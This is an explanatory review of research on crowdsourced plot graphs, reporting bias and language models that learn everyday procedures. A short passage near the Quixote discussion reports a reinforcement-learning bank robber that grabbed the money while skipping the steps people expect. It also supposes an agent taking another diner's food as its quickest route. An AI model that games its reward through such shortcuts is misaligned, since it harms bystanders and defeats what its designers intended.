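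Workers disagreed more about pairs without an arrow in the threshold graph. They were unanimous on only 17 percent of these pairs, compared with 40 percent of the pairs with an arrow. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, who first reported this test in 2012, suggest that people have no firm shared expectation about the order of many unordered pairs. That is reasonable, though workers may also disagree because they have different cinemas in mind or because a short description of an event is unclear. Li and colleagues also propose improving the graph by asking workers the same question whenever the program has low confidence in an order.

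Li suspected that many errors came from the start and end of the date, where fewer stories overlap. Removing the events before buying tickets and three events at the end left 43 pairs. Agreement on unordered pairs then rose from 28 to 33 percent for the threshold graph and from 34 to 40 percent for integer programming. But agreement on ordered pairs fell from 70 to 60 percent for the threshold graph and from 70 to 65 percent for integer programming. The arrows at the two ends were therefore better than average, and the main problem there was missing arrows.

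### Having people repair the stories

Workers can judge a pair of events without knowing the rest of the story, but they have trouble judging in isolation whether two events exclude each other or whether one is optional. Li tested those parts of the graph indirectly, through whole stories about the bank robbery. The graph for this test came from the threshold method, so the results don't show whether integer programming would have produced better stories.

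Li recruited 450 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them 20 to 30 cents each. Each person saw a story as a list of sentences and tried to make it more coherent by deleting sentences, dragging them to new positions or writing up to three new ones. Li took fewer changes as a sign that the story was more coherent. Every story also contained one obviously wrong event, and Li accepted a person's edits only if that person had deleted it.

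The stories came from three sources. Sixty people edited the 60 stories that workers had written, 300 edited 100 stories generated from the graph, and 90 edited 30 random stories. The random stories used events from the same graph but ignored all its rules. The averages were:

| | Written by people | Generated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before editing | 12.78 | 23.14 | 23.00 |
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
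| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |
| Moves per event in the story | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The generated stories combine steps from many writers, so they are much longer than the human ones and offer more to correct. This makes the moves per event a fairer comparison than the totals. (The lengths seem to include the planted event, since the workers' stories average 11.78 sentences without it.) Few people would tell a robbery in such detail, but the editors deleted less than one event per generated story. Their task was to make the story coherent, which didn't require cutting tedious details.

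Two events, waiting in line and opening the bank's door, account for 64.5 percent of the deletions from the generated stories. They appear in only six and nine of the 60 human stories, respectively, but the program couldn't skip events for being rare. Without these two events, the average number of deletions per story falls from 0.76 to 0.27, about the same as for the stories that people wrote. This is good evidence that the exclusions work, because a story that combined incompatible alternatives would have needed more deletions. The results also suggest that letting the program skip rare events would be a simple improvement.

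The number of events people added is less informative, because they could add only three and couldn't choose where to put them. The difference between human and generated stories wasn't statistically significant. A random story had 23 events, so it probably already contained much of what an editor might want to add, but in the wrong place.

The generated stories did much worse on order. Even per event, they needed about five times as many moves as the human stories, though only a third as many as the random ones. Li counted moves with a program that compared each story before and after editing, rather than by tracking the editors' mouse movements, since people sometimes undo their mistakes. The program repeatedly took the event that was out of order with the most others and put it where it fitted best, counting each step as one move.

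Of the moves, 32.3 percent were consistent with the graph, meaning that another legal sequence had the events in the editor's order. In these cases, the graph may have allowed too much, or the editor may have preferred one acceptable order to another. The remaining moves, roughly three per story, violated an arrow in the graph. Some of those arrows look too strict. For example, the graph has Sally press the alarm only in the second half of the story, although a teller could press it earlier. Editors also repeatedly moved the event where John gets into his car from the end of the story to the beginning. Both positions make sense, since a robber may drive both to and from the bank, but an event can appear only once in the graph.

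Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist, suggested to Li that editors might give up on a very incoherent story, which would make it look better than it was. Li instead saw people make more changes than seemed necessary, perhaps because whoever posts a task on Mechanical Turk decides whether to pay, and extra edits look conscientious. If so, workers made some of the 4.88 moves to make sure they were paid. But the people who edited the human stories had the same incentive and made far fewer moves, so it can't explain most of the gap.

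*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, a 2013 paper by Li, Lee-Urban, Johnston and Riedl, describes the generated stories as comparable in quality to simple stories written by untrained people. The additions and deletions fit that description well, but the moves do not.

Li ran another study on how the program tells a story once the events are fixed. Workers wrote more colourful sentences for each event, and the program chose among the available sentences to make a story concise, detailed, positive or negative. Fifty-two students then tried to pick out each kind. Between 75 and 100 percent chose correctly, depending on the style and the situation. Li had first put the events into a sensible order by hand to keep plot mistakes from distracting the readers, so the study tested only the choice of sentences and not the graph.

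### Letting people play

Guzdial and colleagues tested the learned graphs by turning them into games. They collected complete responses from 120 people on Mechanical Turk, who each played a bank robbery game and a movie date game. Forty played games based on the learned graphs. Another 40 played games based on graphs that one of the researchers had corrected, with advice from outside experts, until no further change seemed to help. For the remaining 40, the researchers replaced the arrows and exclusions with random ones. All three versions had the same events, so any difference between them had to come from the rules.

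After each game, the players wrote down any contradictions or nonsense they remembered. They then read through a record of their game and ticked every line that seemed wrong. Guzdial and colleagues disregarded the remembered errors because the form started with three empty boxes and players tended to stop at three. For the ticked errors, they calculated how far the learned graph had come from the random version towards the human one:

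score = (random errors − learned errors) / (random errors − human errors)

| Game | Human-corrected | Learned | Random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery | 3 | 3 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Movie date | 3 | 10 | 18.5 | 54.8% |
| Movie date without its first four events | 3 | 5 | 15 | 83.3% |

The error counts are medians. The learned bank robbery script did as well as the corrected one, while the learned movie date script scored only a little over halfway between the random and corrected scripts. Guzdial and colleagues attribute this to thin data at the start of the date. Removing the first four events raised the score to 83.3 percent, while removing four events at random raised it to only 56.5 percent on average over ten trials, so the first four events were responsible for a large share of the errors. The 83.3 percent helps locate the errors, but it doesn't count as a result for the learned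 script because nobody can play the date without its beginning.

A 2015 Georgia Tech news release gave only the adjusted figures for the movie date and said the system performed 83.3 percent as well as the human-made version. But the score measures how much of the gap between the random and human-made versions the system closed, so it would go up if the random version were worse.

The players also rated statements about the games from 1 to 6. For the bank robbery, their ratings of the learned and corrected versions didn't differ significantly on any question. For the movie date, players understood the learned version less well than the corrected one and felt less able to take an active part, but their enjoyment didn't differ significantly. With 40 players in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The median was three errors even in the corrected games, perhaps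 because people who have to look for errors will find about three in almost anything. If so, the count can't be used to tell a good graph from an excellent one.

Error counts also favour strict graphs, so a graph that allowed only one sensible story might get a perfect score. Players can mark an option that makes no sense, such as opening the bank's door after going in, but they can't mark a sensible option that never appears. Li and colleagues likewise thought that most players wouldn't notice choices lost to overly strict exclusions.

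### Checking the graph against itself

Purdy and Riedl checked their quick estimates against a full count, without human judges. The estimates matched the count 74 percent of the time for the restaurant and 70 percent for the bank robbery. They compare these figures with the 25 percent that a random choice among their four likelihood levels would achieve. That is a low baseline, because a program that always chose the same level would do much better if most of the missing events belonged to that level, and they don't report how common each level was.

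The time saved also depends on whether the full count has to generate every sequence first. If it does, the quick method takes about 1 percent as long. If the sequences are already stored, the quick method runs at 0.5 to 8 times the speed of the full count for the restaurant script and 7 to 20 times for the bank robbery script.

More importantly, the full count is correct only if the graph is correct. The test stories came from the graph and followed all its rules, so a graph full of mistakes could have scored just as well. The researchers also left out the step in which the program matches sentences in a real story to events by comparing nouns and verbs, with verbs given 60 percent of the weight. A wrong match would lead to wrong inferences even from a perfect graph.

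### What to check in a new graph

Anyone who learns a new plot graph could avoid most of these problems with a few additional checks:

- Build one version from the program's own groups and another from corrected groups, and test both.
- Keep some of the workers' stories out of the training and see how many fit at least one legal sequence. If many don't, the graph is too strict.
- Ask people about each order separately, and whether it would seem odd, instead of asking which is more likely. Report how much they disagree.
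- Compare the graph with a simple alternative, such as putting every event at its average position in the stories. Beating random order is easy.
- Look for sensible choices that the graph rules out as well as absurd ones that it allows.
- Give the results for the whole graph before leaving out any weak parts.
- Take some stories that people wrote, and put the same questions about missing events to the program and to human readers.
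- Make sure that people are doing the judging. An obviously wrong event will catch a careless worker, but probably not one who pastes the task into a language model.

Even a graph that passed all these checks might not show what people may or must do, because nobody in these studies asked whether an act was acceptable. Someone editing the bank robbery story for coherence could move the moment when John points his gun at Sally, but had no reason to delete it. Edits to stories about ordinary situations are ambiguous too. An editor who moves a customer's payment to before the customer leaves the pharmacy may think that customers usually pay first or that they have to, and the edit counts as one move either way. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask something else, such as whether the pharmacist could rightly object if the customer left with the drugs without paying.

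## Finding the steps nobody writes down

Somebody who says "I went to the grocery store and then went back home" has probably also parked a car, entered the store and bought groceries. Purdy and Riedl use this example to explain why machines find stories hard to understand. A program can supply the missing steps only if its script contains them, and Scheherazade learns its scripts from stories by people who also leave steps out.

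The philosopher Paul Grice gave the usual explanation for why people leave out obvious steps in 1975: speakers try to give as much information as their listeners need, and no more. Listeners already know that shoppers go in through the door, so a speaker who mentions the door makes them wonder what happened there. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, add that people like to be interesting. They use the term reporting bias for the resulting gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

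### How often people mention things

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". "Inhaled" was nearly six times as common as "exhaled", although people do both about equally often. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The comparison is rough because the text also covers other countries and years, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

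A program that learns from such text inherits the distortion. KNEXT, which turns sentences into general claims about the world, extracted 934,721 instances of the claim that a person may have eyes and 1,568 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. Cyc, the hand-built collection of common sense, once made a similar mistake. It concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its data were famous.

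The assumption behind Scheherazade, that people mention important events more often, is partly right. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people do report unsurprising things if they care about them, such as the homes that a forest fire destroys. Repetition also helps to filter out mistakes. When judges rated 480 of KNEXT's claims, they preferred those it had found at least twice to those it had found only once. Finding a claim more than twice made little further difference to its rating.

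Li's workers were told to describe everything from beginning to end, so they should leave out less than people writing on the web, but people given instructions like these still skip steps. When Modi and colleagues asked people to describe a flight as if to a child, more than a third mentioned fastening their seat belt and nobody mentioned unfastening it. The researchers therefore created a label for the first event and none for the second, reasoning that scripts describe the steps that stand out in people's minds and needn't include every necessary one. That is reasonable for a theory of memory, but a machine that followed the resulting script would not unfasten its seat belt before trying to get up.

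### One act that looks like two alternatives

A step that only some people mention can do more damage than one that nobody mentions. Li's restaurant writers usually mentioned either finding a table or sitting down, but not both. Scheherazade uses this pattern to identify events that exclude each other, so it could wrongly treat the two steps as alternatives.

Suppose that 28 of 60 invented restaurant stories mention finding a table, 27 mention sitting down, and three mention both. The test for mutual exclusion, which compares these counts with those expected if the events were unrelated, gives:

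| Combination | Stories | Expected if unrelated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and sitting | 3 | 12.6 | −0.072 |
| Table only | 25 | 15.4 | 0.202 |
| Sitting only | 24 | 14.4 | 0.204 |
| Neither | 8 | 17.6 | −0.105 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 0.229 |

The total of about 0.23 is far above the 0.05 threshold Li used for the bank robbery, and the two middle rows add up to more than zero, so the program treats finding a table and sitting down as alternatives. The evidence for this is even stronger than it was for separating the gun from the note in the invented robbery stories, where the total was 0.136.

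If all three stories that mention both finding a table and sitting down put the table first, Li's formula gives that order a confidence of 0.75, enough for an arrow even at the higher threshold of 0.7. Finding a table then comes before sitting down but also rules it out. Unless there is another route to sitting down, the program resolves this contradiction by making finding a table optional and allowing customers to sit only if they haven't found one.

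Readers hardly notice this mistake in a generated story. When a customer finds a table and looks at the menu, they assume that the customer sat down, as the writers expected. The mistake matters more when the program has to answer questions. Purdy and Riedl's method discards every event that a known event excludes, so if a story mentions that the customer found a table, the program will infer that the customer did not sit down. SAM, which used a handwritten script, could have filled in this step correctly.

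Li seems to have regarded some exclusions of this kind as desirable. In the movie date graph, the program did not mark John driving to Sally's house and John picking Sally up as mutually exclusive, and Li counted this as an error because both describe the same event. The exclusion makes sense for telling a story, where one description is enough. But a program using it to understand a story would read that John picked Sally up and infer that he did not drive to her house. A dashed line in the graph can mean either that two events cannot both happen or that a story needs only one of them, and the program cannot distinguish these cases.

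This also weakens Li's distinction between what happens in a story and what the narrator mentions, because Scheherazade learned the events from stories whose narrators had already left some out.

### Telling an omission from a real choice

The four counts in the table could equally well describe customers who pay in cash or by card, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell whether writers are leaving something out or describing different visits.

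Some of the missing information may be elsewhere in the same stories. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking at what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt", for example, implies that people normally have two legs. If a customer finds a table and later stands up, the customer must have sat down in between. Cash payments often lead to change, while card payments don't, so a mention of change suggests that the customer paid in cash. A step that follows both kinds of payment, such as going home, is little help in telling which one occurred.

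The word "but" is another clue. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. In the same way, "John found a table but ate standing up" would show that people who find a table usually sit. However, Li's rules discourage compound sentences, where "but" would usually appear. Gordon and Van Durme describe related research at Oregon State University on facts that imply other facts. People seldom mention that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, but they may well mention that one was born in Egypt. By this reasoning, a story that doesn't mention sitting is weak evidence that the customer sat.

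A small experiment would give stronger evidence. The researcher could ask a second group of workers to include how each person moves around the room. If the number of stories that mention both a table and sitting rises from three to 40, the first group left out a step. The new instructions should not change how many customers pay twice.

The simplest test is to show workers a story that mentions only the table and ask whether the customer also sat down. Some workers might say yes to be agreeable, so the researcher should ask the same kind of question about pairs that really are alternatives, such as cash and card. The workers' answers would cost little, because only the pairs that the program would treat as alternatives need checking. The test would not help with the seat belt, because no story mentions undoing it and so there is no pair to check.

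### Ways to recover the missing steps

Pooling stories from many writers works well when different people leave out different things. In the invented restaurant stories, 52 of the 60 writers mention the table or sitting down, and both events easily get into the graph. Pooling fails when everyone leaves out the same thing. Collecting 600 accounts of flights instead of 60 might produce one or two that mention undoing the seat belt, and a program that ignores rare events would discard them. Modi and colleagues added an event label only if they expected to use it in at least five stories. One person who took a bath mentioned airing the bathroom afterwards, and that step was labeled "other".

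Bullet-point lists may capture some steps that stories miss. DeScript has lists for the same ten situations as InScript, and Modi and colleagues used them to add events missing from their labels for the stories. They don't report how many they added, so this is only weak evidence for lists. People who write lists may also assume that the reader knows the routine.

Asking for every detail puts a heavy burden on writers. Li describes a study in which Weltman and colleagues asked ten participants for highly detailed steps, with their causes, for stories told in pictures. After two hours of training, two participants couldn't finish the task, and four others agreed to do only the bare minimum.

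It seems to work better to ask for a particular kind of information. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this with captions for photographs, which have the advantage that the researcher can see what the writer could have reported. They took 100 photographs and collected a caption for each under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing collections. The one for COCO asks for a plain description and tells people not to describe what might have happened before or afterwards. Those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo ask for the number and position of objects. The researchers wrote the fourth set themselves and asked for all four kinds of information in the table, which shows how many of the 100 captions contained each:

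| Information in the caption | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| What is absent | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can evidently describe what is absent or what comes next, but they rarely do so unless asked. Asking about number and position led to almost no increase in mentions of what came before or after. In a separate test, Kamath and colleagues required longer captions, and people wrote more about what they already tended to mention but not about what they tended to leave out. A minimum length for stories would therefore probably add detail about the meal without getting people to mention the seat belt.

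This may explain why Li's reminder about the table and the chair had so little effect, since one example may not carry over to other steps. The instructions would have to name every missing step, and a researcher who could do that wouldn't need the workers. A partial solution is to ask about types of step. For everything that a character opens, fastens or picks up, the researcher could ask what happens to it later. That question would recover the seat belt without anyone thinking of it in advance.

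Another approach is to ask workers what would go wrong if somebody skipped a step. Li and colleagues suggested questions like this for finding causes, but they report no results to compare with the captions. The wording would matter because, according to a theory Li mentions, people call something a cause only if it is both necessary and abnormal. A train wreck may require a heavy train, a high speed and a faulty rail, but most people will blame the rail. If asked why John was able to eat, workers may look for something unusual and leave out the chair again. It would be better to ask whether John could have eaten without sitting down. Most people would say that he could, but that it would be odd, and we would learn more about the chair from that answer than from an arrow.

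The other option is to watch people instead of asking them. Gordon and Van Durme suggest taking mundane actions from samples of video, and Orkin and Roy's virtual restaurant already records such actions. A camera on a plane would show every passenger undoing a seat belt, but it would also show them blinking and scratching their noses, so someone would still have to decide which actions belong in the script. Written stories are good at showing what people think matters, so the two sources could complement each other. The most informative study would film people in a restaurant and then have them write about their visit. It would show how often they leave out each step, and a program could use those rates to correct its counts.

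### Language models

Large language models learn from the kind of text that Gordon and Van Durme examined, so researchers have tested whether they reproduce its distortions. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time could generalize, which made them better at judging the plausibility of common actions that go unmentioned. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare actions, which amplified the bias in their training text.

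Many of the next studies were about colour. According to *The World of an Octopus* (2021), the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in a large collection of books, because writers don't need to say that a banana is yellow. Training models on images as well as text reduced the effect of this reporting bias but did not remove it. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) also found that images helped, while making the models bigger did not. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger models, including GPT-3, and concluded that these could overcome some types of reporting bias from text alone. The difference in the size of the models tested may explain why the two 2022 studies reached different results.

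People who depend on what others say can have the same problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflect the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

Kamath and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind won't solve the problem, because people keep leaving out the same things. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another. They tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, trained with different amounts of data and computing power. More computing power didn't help the models recognize where things are or what comes before or after, and it helped only slightly with recognizing what is absent. It did help with counting, but matching people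 would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power.

Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help much either. An OpenCLIP model trained this way did worse than its English counterpart on three of the four tests. On the fourth, absence, it did slightly better but still scored below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same kinds of information. That is plausible, but one small model is weak evidence for it.

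The title of their paper is too strong as a forecast for all models. On the test of before and after, where guessing would score 50 percent, the OpenCLIP models in their main comparison scored between 51.5 and 59 percent, but OpenAI's o1 scored 97 percent. On the test of absence, o1 scored 65 percent and GPT-4o scored 22 percent, just below chance. Both models are now old, and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from scale, better data or training in reasoning. The study does show that collecting more ordinary captions is an inefficient way to teach a model what captions leave out.

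Better instructions help produce better training data, but Kamath and colleagues measured only a modest gain. They gave one model about 26,000 extra examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, the same share that their own instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. With the same number of extra examples but the usual 7 percent involving counting, the score rose only to 50.7 percent.

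Having a model write the data doesn't avoid the problem, because models learn from people to leave out the obvious. GPT-4 wrote much of the data for LLaVA-1.5 and was prompted to mention numbers and positions. It did so more often than the people who wrote the COCO captions, but many of its statements were wrong, such as placing something on the left that was on the right. A current model would make fewer such mistakes but could still leave out obvious steps. It may correctly answer that restaurant customers sit down, yet omit this from a story for the same reason a person would, so we have to test its knowledge with direct questions.

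### Rules that go without saying

Customers waiting for their lunch don't take food from the next table. No worker would write this in a story about a restaurant, for the same reason that nobody mentions undoing a seat belt. Gordon and Van Durme give a similar example from shopping: people don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because everyone knows that paying makes the book yours. Facts about who owns what are therefore among the first things people leave out of a story, and most rules about taking things depend on those facts.

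An unstated rule is harder to recover than an unstated step. A video can show customers sitting down, but when nobody takes another person's food, it can't show that they are obeying a rule. Nobody sings during lunch either, and nothing in the video indicates that taking the food would be theft while singing would only be odd.

The difference matters once a machine has to act. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes Quixote, a system that learns a script from stories with Li's method and uses it to train a virtual character. The character gets a reward for each script event it completes, and uses trial and error to look for the most efficient way from one event to the next. This is a sensible way to fill a gap such as walking to the counter. But suppose the writers mention ordering and eating and leave out the cashier handing over the food. If the virtual restaurant allows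 it, the quickest way to start eating may be to take the nearest tray.

Harrison and Riedl trained a virtual bank robber without any stories, rewarding it only for leaving the bank with the money. It walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with the teller. The most efficient behavior can be far from what people expect. Rewarding the steps that people mention in their stories prevents such shortcuts, but the robber can still skip steps that the stories leave out.

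Reporting bias may help somewhat here. People have little reason to write that they ate only their own lunch, but they may well complain if someone steals it, and the complaint will probably make clear that stealing it was wrong. Li asked workers how a visit unfolds, not what had gone wrong on one. Asking workers about bad visits too would probably reveal many of the missing rules, but also give a very misleading impression of how often people break them.

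## Getting scripts from a large language model

Large language models learn from web text such as recipes, travel diaries, how-to articles and complaints about stolen lunches. A researcher can now ask a model how a pharmacy visit goes instead of paying people to describe one.

### Learning routines by predicting text

A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its guesses, to make the right word a little more likely. If a text reads "The pharmacist handed over the pills, and John took out his", a model that favours "wallet" will do better than one that favours "toothbrush". Over billions of texts, the weights come to reflect which events go together and in what order. But nobody enters a pharmacy script or can point to the part of the weights that contains one.

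In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tracked how the ability to write procedures develops as a model is trained. They extracted 351,162 procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 as a test. A model receives a goal, a list of materials and a number of steps, and writes the procedure. A second model then looks for any failure serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal. Even a small model began to succeed on some procedures after about 5 percent of its main training. Models soon learned to write the right number of steps with little repetition, but the content kept improving long after that.

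The researchers also checked whether models simply memorize how-to pages. They showed one model the same pages up to ten times late in its training. It became almost perfect at predicting the words of those pages, but its score for writing the procedures rose only from 14.0 to 16.5 percent. A larger model's score rose from 33.3 to 37.9 percent. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from patterns that many texts share.

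### The first scripts from language models

Chambers and Jurafsky tested their program by removing one event from a chain and having the program guess it. In 2015, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues recast this test as language modelling, since guessing a missing event is much like guessing a missing word. But a good score doesn't prove much. *Goal-Oriented Script Construction* (Lyu, Zhang and Callison-Burch, 2021) points out that the test chains came to include many uninformative events, such as "say" and "be", which language models learn to exploit.

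A harder test is to ask a model for a whole script. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, tried 16 ways of prompting three models to write one. BART and T5 produced nothing usable. GPT-2 produced a script in which a cake was baked, cooled and served before it was put in the oven.

Sancheti and Rudinger then trained GPT-2 on lists from DeScript and added programs that removed irrelevant steps, deleted exact repeats and corrected the order. With one of the prompts, these corrections raised the share of relevant steps from 73 to 83 percent, and the share of neighbouring steps in the right order from 74 to 88 percent. The programs couldn't restore missing steps. The system also did badly on some situations unlike those in its training lists, such as surfing the internet, where its script included renting a surfboard.

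The earlier training on web text still helped a great deal. With the same prompt, GPT-2 scored 32.4 for overlap with people's lists when trained on both web text and the DeScript lists, but only 16.8 when trained on the DeScript lists alone. However, the overlap score is a rough measure and did not correlate significantly with the researchers' own judgements of quality.

Sancheti and Rudinger corrected the order of the steps with a program that judged which step in each pair comes first and drew an arrow for each pair. Only about two thirds of the resulting graphs were free of cycles, and for the rest the program kept the original order. Lyu and colleagues instead counted how many other steps each step came before, and sorted the steps by that count. This always produces an order, but sometimes the order makes no sense. For example, their script for obtaining travel documents begins with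 the authority granting approval and ends with the applicant paying the fee.

Both systems put the steps in a single sequence. In the same year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues used language models in proScript to generate scripts with a partial order, as in a plot graph. In 2023, Siyu Yuan and colleagues used a large language model to produce CoScript, a collection of scripts for goals with constraints, such as baking a cake for somebody with diabetes.

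### What newer models can do

GPT-2's mistakes are very weak evidence about current models. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 much newer models on 6,885 procedures from wikiHow. The table shows the results for two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7% | 78.8% |
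| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Find a step that belongs to another procedure | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Write the whole procedure | 92.1% | 84.5% |

Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid procedure 92 percent of the time but put the steps of an existing one in order only 63 percent of the time. The scoring probably explains much of the gap. The judge accepts any order that works when a model writes a procedure, but a reordered procedure has to match the reference exactly, even if two steps could be swapped without harm. For procedures with nine or more steps, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact order only 33.1 percent of the time, but its answers were often close. A plot graph would be a fairer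 answer key, because a tester could accept every order the graph allows.

Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. When people checked 200 of the procedures, only 81.5 percent were approved by a majority. The judge for the writing tasks is a small language model that agreed with most people on 82.5 percent of a sample, so a score of 92.1 percent is less exact than it looks. Rahmani and colleagues also removed optional steps from the procedures, so the test can't measure whether a model has learned which steps people may skip.

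They repeated the tests on 214 procedures published in 2026, after the release of all the models except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over all the models, the first three scores hardly changed, but the score for ordering fell by 8.3 points and the score for writing whole procedures by 16.2. The models may have partly memorized the older articles. The newer procedures may also be harder, since memorization added at most about six points when Chang and colleagues made models memorize pages.

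Constraints are easy to overlook when a procedure that breaks them still looks complete. One of the goals in *How2Everything* is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. The seller must notify the other owners and give them 30 days to say whether they want to buy it. A model wrote a fluent procedure that went from the notice to the sale without the 30-day wait. Procedures with more steps were consistently harder for the models, and common failures included missing or incorrect times and quantities.

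A model that has learned the usual order well may also miss an unusual one. In *What Happens When* (2025), three models put the events of videos in order, first with the original videos and then with the events within each video shuffled. When a model got a video right before the shuffling and wrong afterwards, it gave the same answer both times in more than 78 percent of cases, describing how such an activity normally goes instead of what the video showed. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now old, so current models may well do better. The test would be easy to repeat in writing, with a story in which John pays before the pharmacist fills his prescription.

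### Sixty stories from one model

A researcher can also treat the model as a crowd, collecting many stories from it and building a plot graph from them. Nour and colleagues did something similar when they asked GPT-4o-mini ten times about an average day. They put the events in the order most common across the ten lists, which gives a single sequence. Li's method could also find alternatives and events with no fixed order, if the stories contain them.

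For a pharmacy visit, the researcher would give a model Li's instructions 60 times, in separate conversations so that no story influences the next. John is the customer and Sally is the pharmacist. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the stories will differ. The results might look like this, with invented numbers throughout:

| What happens in the story | 60 people | 60 stories from one model |
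|---|---|---|
| Sally explains the drug before John pays | 35 | 57 |
| Sally explains the drug after John pays | 25 | 3 |
| John pays by card | 38 | 59 |
| John pays in cash | 22 | 1 |
| The drug is out of stock and John comes back later | 4 | 0 |

With the stories from people, the confidence that the explanation comes first is again about 0.88, so a threshold of 0.9 would leave the two events unordered. With the model's stories, it is almost 1, so the arrow passes any reasonable threshold. The single sentence about cash would probably count as noise. In the small pharmacy graph with five events, losing the cash payment also removes the change, which leaves only one of the three legal sequences: delivery, card, departure. The second trip for an out-of-stock drug disappears altogether.

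Li's formula can't reveal the problem because it treats each story as if a different writer wrote it. Collecting another 6,000 stories from the model would only make the researcher more certain of the patterns the model tends to produce.

The invented numbers may exaggerate the loss, but studies of fiction suggest that it is real. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took prompts and stories from an online writing forum and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. They compared the stories in threes, asking which of two was closer to a third. When the third story and one of the other two came from the same model, those two were the closer match 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. When people had written both, they were the closer match 30.8 percent of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a model's more than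 another person's. Making the models' word choices more random or telling them what to avoid did little to help.

Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models converge on an average story. This is partly an advantage for scripts, since much of what we want to know is how an average pharmacy visit goes, but a plot graph must also include the variations.

The frequencies are a bigger problem, because Scheherazade relies on them to separate important events from noise. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories, with no instructions about the subject. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories, and about half had a lighthouse. One of the models has public training data, and only 3.8 percent of the stories in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words. How often something appears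 in a model's stories is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears in the training text, let alone how often it happens. The distortion may be milder for routines, because a request for a story about a pharmacy visit leaves a model less freedom than a request for any story.

Using several models probably wouldn't make the stories much more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel asked human judges to compare a model's story with one by a different model and one by a person, and the judges chose the other model's story as the closer one 91.1 percent of the time. Naming a place in the prompt may not help either. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's stories for 236 countries mostly had the same plot.

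It would be better to ask the model directly how pharmacy visits differ, which steps people skip and which can happen in either order. A model that mentions cash in one story out of 60 will almost certainly list it when asked how customers pay. The answers would supply the alternatives but not their frequencies, which the researcher could get by asking people a few short questions about their last visit. The savings on stories would help pay for this, since Hamilton and Mimno paid only $180 for their 20,000 stories, or less than a cent each.

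### Why agents use written procedures again

Programmers have also begun to give language models explicit procedures to follow, mostly when the models work as agents. An agent carries out a task with tools, for example by searching for a flight, reading the results and booking a seat. It may have learned what every step involves and still lose track of what it has done. Errors also add up. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the task succeeds about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

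Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, used a hierarchical task network, an old planning technique that divides a task into smaller and smaller subtasks. Their system gives the model one subtask at a time and has a model check the result before moving on. They tested it on 43 travel requests with GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Without the network, the model never booked the first flight correctly. With a network written by people, it got the first flight right in 81.4 percent of cases, both flights in 60.5 percent, and the flights and hotel in 39.5 percent. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, a much smaller model with a network beat GPT-oss-120b without one. Networks written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped, but less overall.

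These gains depend partly on how badly the model did alone. GPT-oss-120b tended to read the same two files over and over until its time ran out. A model that doesn't get stuck this way has less to gain from a network.

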